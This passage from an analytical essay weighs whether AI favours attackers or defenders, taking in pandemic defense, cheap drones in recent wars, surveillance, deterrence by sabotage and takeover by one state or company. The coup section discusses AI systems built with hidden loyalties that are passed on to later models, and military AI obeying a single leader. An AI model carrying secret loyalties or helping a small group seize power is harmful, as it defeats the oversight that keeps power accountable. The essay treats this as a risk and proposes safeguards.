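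If prevention fails, the defender has to detect an outbreak early and slow it, and AI helps with this too. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines* (Cara, 2026) reports that an AI-designed vaccine against several coronaviruses appeared safe and produced an immune response in its first human trial. But a first trial doesn't show that a vaccine prevents disease, and each vaccine covers only certain pathogens. Cleaning indoor air with filters, ventilation or germicidal ultraviolet light works against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has identified yet.

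No government can cover every person as an army covers a border, so defensive saturation in the strict sense is out of reach. For a contagious disease, however, the defender doesn't need it. If each case would infect R others, and two independent measures block shares a and b of those infections, each case infects

R × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

others, and the outbreak shrinks once this number falls below 1. Suppose R is 3. Clean air that blocks 40 percent of infections leaves 1.8 per case, so the outbreak still grows. If testing and isolation then block half of the rest, the number falls to 0.9. Two imperfect defenses can together do what neither does alone.

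This works only if the measures are in place early and nearly everywhere. A country that has cleaned the air in its offices but not in its crowded housing may still have an outbreak in the housing. If a disease doesn't spread between people, there is no chain of infection to break, so everyone exposed needs protection or treatment.

### Cheap drones in recent wars

The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), which the AI researcher Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, depicts palm-sized drones that recognize a face and fire a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers use them to kill politicians and students. The argument behind the film is that one person could launch a thousand drones that find their own targets, whereas a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them. The number of victims would therefore depend on how many weapons the attacker can buy.

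The defense analyst Paul Scharre replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017) that the story requires governments to mass-produce such weapons, fail to keep them from terrorists and have no defense against them. He pointed out that chicken wire would stop drones that small. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, examined the larger drones used in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It found that these drones were vulnerable to air defenses and jamming, and that using them well took trained crews and support from other forces. It concluded that drones do not make weak actors equal to strong ones.

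Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 is good evidence both for and against the view that small groups are gaining the power to attack. Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and, by American estimates, destroyed about ten warplanes. The drones were cheap, but a state intelligence agency spent a year and a half preparing the operation.

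The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, tested cheap drones on a larger scale. Iran's Shahed-136, which flies into its target and explodes, costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, while the interceptor missiles fired at it cost millions, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). By March 4, the United Arab Emirates had detected 941 drones and intercepted 876, or 93 percent. Military Times (2026) quotes an estimate that Gulf states were spending $20 to $28 on defense for every dollar Iran spent on drones.

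Iran could therefore gain even from the drones it lost. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* finds that the drones had less effect through direct military damage than through disrupting infrastructure and using up interceptors. Fox News cites estimates that Bahrain may have fired up to 87 percent of its Patriot missiles, and the Emirates and Kuwait about 75 percent, though Iran was launching ballistic missiles as well as drones.

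The cost advantage depends on what the defender fires. Ukraine also began by using Patriots against Shaheds, found this unsustainable and turned to cheaper weapons such as truck-mounted guns, an analyst told Middle East Eye. It now makes interceptor drones for about $1,000 (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*). Even if it took five of them to stop one $20,000 Shahed, the defender would spend a quarter as much as the attacker. This is close to the drone-against-drone defense that Garfinkel and Dafoe considered plausible, although the defender still needs radar and crews in the right places.

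So far, states that can mass-produce drones have gained more than small groups. Russia builds the Shahed design by the thousands, according to Kyiv Post's *Gulf Defenses Unprepared for Iranian Drones, Analysts Say*, and the United States has copied it and used the copy against Iran. One analyst quoted in IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles* thought a single engineer with the right parts could assemble 12 Shaheds in a ten-hour shift. But Iran's campaign used hundreds of drones in a few days and required a supply of engines, electronics and explosives. Yemen's Houthi movement, which is not a recognized state, has used drones in combat, but it governs territory and gets help from Iran. Weaker states have gained too, since Iran imposed heavy costs on richer opponents.

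These wars don't settle the question *Slaughterbots* raised. Shaheds mostly fly to coordinates entered before launch, so they succeed more because they are cheap than because of AI. Better autonomy would reduce the need for pilots and for radio links that defenders can jam, two of the limits skeptics rely on. A crowd in a peaceful city also has no air defense, so a small group would need far fewer drones there than Iran needed in the Gulf.

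### Policing or decentralized defense

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if small groups could easily kill millions, preventing such attacks would take far stronger policing and global governance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines, for example, that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common materials.

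Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity. The default condition has three features: states can't reliably prevent their citizens from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

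Ordinary policing would not be enough. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion would contain about 8,000 of them, and police who stopped 99 percent would still miss 80. Bostrom therefore describes an extreme remedy in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI flags suspicious behavior, and officers intervene. The system would have to be global, because a single country that refused to take part could shelter an attacker who harms all the others.

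Bostrom does not recommend building global surveillance now, and acknowledges that it could entrench a despotism. That danger is hard to remove, because a system able to find every would-be bomber could also find every dissident, journalist and judge who resists its operators. With AI doing the watching, the operators would need few willing employees, and no foreign state would be outside the system to shelter their victims. Using such a system to stop small groups from destroying civilization would give the small group running it almost unlimited power, and the institutions trusted to restrain that group would be under its surveillance.

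The argument also depends on mass destruction being easy, which the evidence on pathogens and drones does not yet show. As long as attackers need materials and equipment, governments can check a few suppliers instead of watching everyone. According to an analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), denying information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state program mostly has to be deterred.

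In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, where the "d" can also stand for "decentralized" or "differential." Its supporters would speed up technologies that make defense easier, and prefer ones that people can use without a central authority. Buterin's historical example is Switzerland, where mountains made communities hard to conquer and so helped them stay self-governing. Modern equivalents would include clean indoor air, open vaccine research and secure software.

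Clean air fits this program well, because a filter is useless as a weapon and a school can install one without anyone's permission. But part of the benefit goes to strangers who never catch the disease, so building owners will tend to spend too little without subsidies or rules. DNA screening can protect privacy, since one system, SecureDNA, checks orders without revealing them or its list of hazards. But some suppliers may decline to screen, and getting them to do so probably takes a law. Other defenses can also be used to attack, such as AI models that find software flaws and interceptor drones, which could be adapted to chase cars.

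Timing is a harder problem, since the defender may need years to test a vaccine or refit buildings. Buterin accepts that defense might not be ready, and in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he proposes making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that were not enough, he suggests that governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. To allow this, the most powerful AI chips would run only with weekly approval from three international bodies, which could authorize all the chips or none. The bodies therefore could not favor one country or company, but any one of them could shut down all of these chips by withholding its approval.

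## How one state, company or small group could overpower the rest

Buterin's all-or-nothing rule for AI chips would stop any one country or company from advancing while the others stood still. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described how, without such a limit, one AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others.

### A decisive strategic advantage

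The argument is that a state or company could build better AI than its rivals and have that AI take over AI research, so that the leader also improves faster. The leader could then turn its AI into superior weapons or a much larger economy, and its rivals could neither catch up nor strike back in time. Bostrom thinks much depends on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If it takes days or weeks, probably only one project will get there before the others start, whereas several will get there if it takes decades.

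The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a lead in AI would last. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that most progress comes from many small innovations, which competitors copy, buy or find for themselves. Open-weight models, which trail the frontier by only months, fit this pattern. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* points out that a rival could also steal the leader's model, because a trained model is just a set of files. But a gap of a few months can matter more as research speeds up. If AI speeds up progress tenfold, a rival six months behind lacks what used to be five years of progress.

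MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think an acceleration of that size is likely. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI's total is close to the human total, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, which probably include much weapons testing.

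Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, questions whether automated research would produce a single dominant system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expects AI to come as many services, each with a bounded task such as writing code or designing a chip. Developers could combine these services to automate research, and many customers could use them. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI agent will take over, but a weaker reason to doubt that one owner will, since a government or company that controls the chips can decide who gets the services.

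Turning better AI into military power may also be slow. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. Ding allows that self-improving AI might spread faster, but he points to a small OpenAI team that built a software product without writing any code by hand. Even that team spent every Friday for a time cleaning up the AI's poor work, and an army would have far more to reorganize.

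The last step is the hardest, because a state with much better weapons still has little to gain from attacking a rival whose nuclear missiles would survive. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview that AI can't confer total dominance while nuclear states keep this ability to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize V that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

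V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here I is the upfront cost, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 10 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth 910 to justify it. If the chance is 90 percent, a prize of about 12 is enough. The paper contrasts such a strike with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive work, and finds that the loser of that race has no way to retaliate. But it assumes that AGI brings absolute domination, which is the point in dispute.

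It therefore matters whether AI could raise π. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could raise it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines first went to sea, the science would be fifty years past the level expected, without the speed-up, when that submarine retires.

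Better missile defense could also concentrate power, because a state with a strong enough shield could attack without much fear of retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's warship example, 100 missiles score 20 hits when each faces two interceptors. The same formula gives 0.08 hits when each faces ten.

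The formula leaves out decoys and the risk that so many interceptors would interfere with one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. The paper adds that a state that wrongly fears that its nuclear deterrent is vulnerable may still be quicker to use it in a crisis.

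### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to act first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on this motive. If each great power knows that its rivals will sabotage any AI project that threatens to dominate them, none has much reason to start one. The attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centers and, at the extreme, to wider hostilities. To limit the harm, states would build data centers far from cities, accept inspections and tell one another what would provoke them.

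Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if AI projects remain easier to sabotage than to protect. In this case an advantage for attackers keeps power spread out, while strong defenses would let a leader escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that projects are easier to sabotage for now, because the largest data centers are hard to hide or bury, the companies' security is lax and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. They want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also favor deterrence in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), but they warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

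Critics doubt that states could agree on when to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose acting when thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis replies in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this threshold leaves almost no time to respond. He adds that a state could easily approach it in small steps, since AI already does part of the work and no single increase looks like an act of aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the threshold and superintelligence, and that vague threats can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly what would trigger it, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

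States may also struggle to detect a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers are poor guides to it. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 owed much to better algorithms, and American officials admitted that they had not expected it. A state that misses a rival's breakthrough could lose its independence. False alarms are also possible. If China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for dominance, which could start a war.

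It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Larger attacks might do more, but the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. China might therefore accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

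Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that states would be tempted to attack one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a good argument for agreeing on limits and inspections in advance, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter a government that thinks its survival depends on winning.

### Whether democracies should hold the lead

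Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a coalition of democracies to have the best AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he hopes they could turn their lead into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991" in which autocracies can't undermine or conquer them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues further that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that need. It also argues that if China had built a model like Mythos first, its government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

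Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in AI by 2028, but only if they tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. They start from a strong position, since Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also expects a comfortable lead to make AI safer, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without enough testing.

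Rendall and colleagues think racing for this lead is reckless because the United States might lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds. They see little sign that China is yet set on reaching superintelligence first, so an American sprint could provoke China into racing. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would be safer either, and warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation on safety harder. Anthropic thinks such cooperation is most likely when the United States is well ahead, but it also has a commercial interest in the controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

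If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about how states behave, a 12-to-24-month lead would also tempt China to sabotage American data centers. Anthropic's case is strongest if the lead comes from controls already in place and stays too small to threaten China's survival. But a lead that small would give democracies less of the protection Anthropic wants for them.

The plan also requires trusting the winner. Yudkowsky has argued that preventing catastrophe probably requires a "pivotal act", a single drastic step to stop others from building dangerous AI. The researcher Andrew Critch objects that developers who plan such a step will frighten their rivals and make conflict more likely. Even a leading democracy with no such plan might not stay democratic, and a small group that seized power there would inherit the country's lead over the rest of the world.

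### Coups with AI in place of soldiers

Someone who wants to seize a government has always needed other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to sign, and workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders, and the designers might never settle what the robots should do when an order is illegal.
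- Someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems. The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models could pass the loyalty on to the ones that the army buys.
- A few people could have sole access to the strongest AI, and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into other people's systems.

A plotter wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. In the third case, the plotter might not need an official position. If many military robots share a software flaw, a group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could disable some and take over others. An advantage for cyberattackers would then help a small group overpower a state, but only if the state lacked comparable tools to find the flaw first.

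Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and most of its scenarios also require robots that can replace soldiers. It proposes safeguards based on the three dangers. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, have independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and maintain security that even senior executives can't bypass. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to seize power. Developers would also share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions, so that each could keep the others in check.

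Sharing advanced AI capabilities widely is risky because they can also help people make weapons or hack hospitals. Giving them only to courts, legislatures and outside auditors is less risky than releasing them to everyone, but each additional holder is another target for theft.

Armies adopt new equipment slowly and have strong reasons to distrust robots that might turn on their commanders. Forethought replies that fear of a rival could rush them. A second objection is that AI could be a better check than soldiers, since a well-trained system might refuse an illegal order that a frightened recruit would obey. Forethought agrees that AI won't be blindly loyal by default, but in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. A powerful leader could also remove many safeguards before acting. Forethought admits this but answers that a leader could not unilaterally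 remove some of them, such as government oversight of AI companies, and that the rest will be harder to remove if they work efficiently and their supporters have made a convincing case for them.

Anthropic and the Pentagon have already clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the US military was using the company's Claude model in operations against Iran. A company that can refuse the government is a check on it, much as soldiers have been, but it is also a private group that holds power over the armed forces without being elected.

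Exclusive access is the most immediate of Forethought's three concerns because it could be dangerous even if AI had not yet replaced people in armies and governments. AI companies already use new models internally, with few safety guardrails, for months before releasing more restricted versions to the public. When Forethought wrote in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. If AI research sped up, a delay of a few months could hide a very large gap in capability between internal and public models. If AI also replaced the researchers, only a few executives might still have access to the strongest models, and outsiders might not know how strong those models were.

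### AI surveillance and protest in China

Rulers already use AI to hold on to power. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition technology.

It is harder to tell whether the technology prevented later protests, because places that expect trouble may buy the most. The researchers therefore used the weather, since people are more likely to protest when it is good. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less, which suggests that the technology reduced protest. Repression also helped the industry that supplied the technology, since companies that won contracts produced about 49 percent more software in the following two years.

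All these local governments answer to one ruling party, and neither the courts nor the press can do much to restrain the police. So the study can't show what the same cameras would do in a democracy, where judges can forbid some uses and voters can remove the officials responsible. It also doesn't test the loss of human enforcers that Forethought and Anthropic fear, because the cameras helped the police find people but officers still had to make the arrests.

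### Concentration without an attack

Power could also concentrate without a war, a coup or a hacked computer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies, much as some governments rely on oil revenue, and it would have less reason to listen to everyone else. Citizens might keep the vote but lose the ability to stop production by striking. Nobody would have to plan this, since each employer that replaces workers with cheaper AI makes governments and companies less dependent on people.

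Markets could also concentrate power. A frontier model is expensive to build but cheap to provide to each additional customer, which favors a few large companies. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. Large AI companies could cut a weaker country off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country's small economic lead could compound until that country outgrew all the others without attacking any of them.

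None of this is certain, because cheap open-weight models may keep prices down and give customers alternatives, and a government could tax AI companies heavily and share the proceeds. But a country that no one could invade or hack could still end up with a few people controlling nearly all of its income. The offense–defense balance doesn't measure that kind of power, and spreading it more widely would take elections, taxes and competition law.
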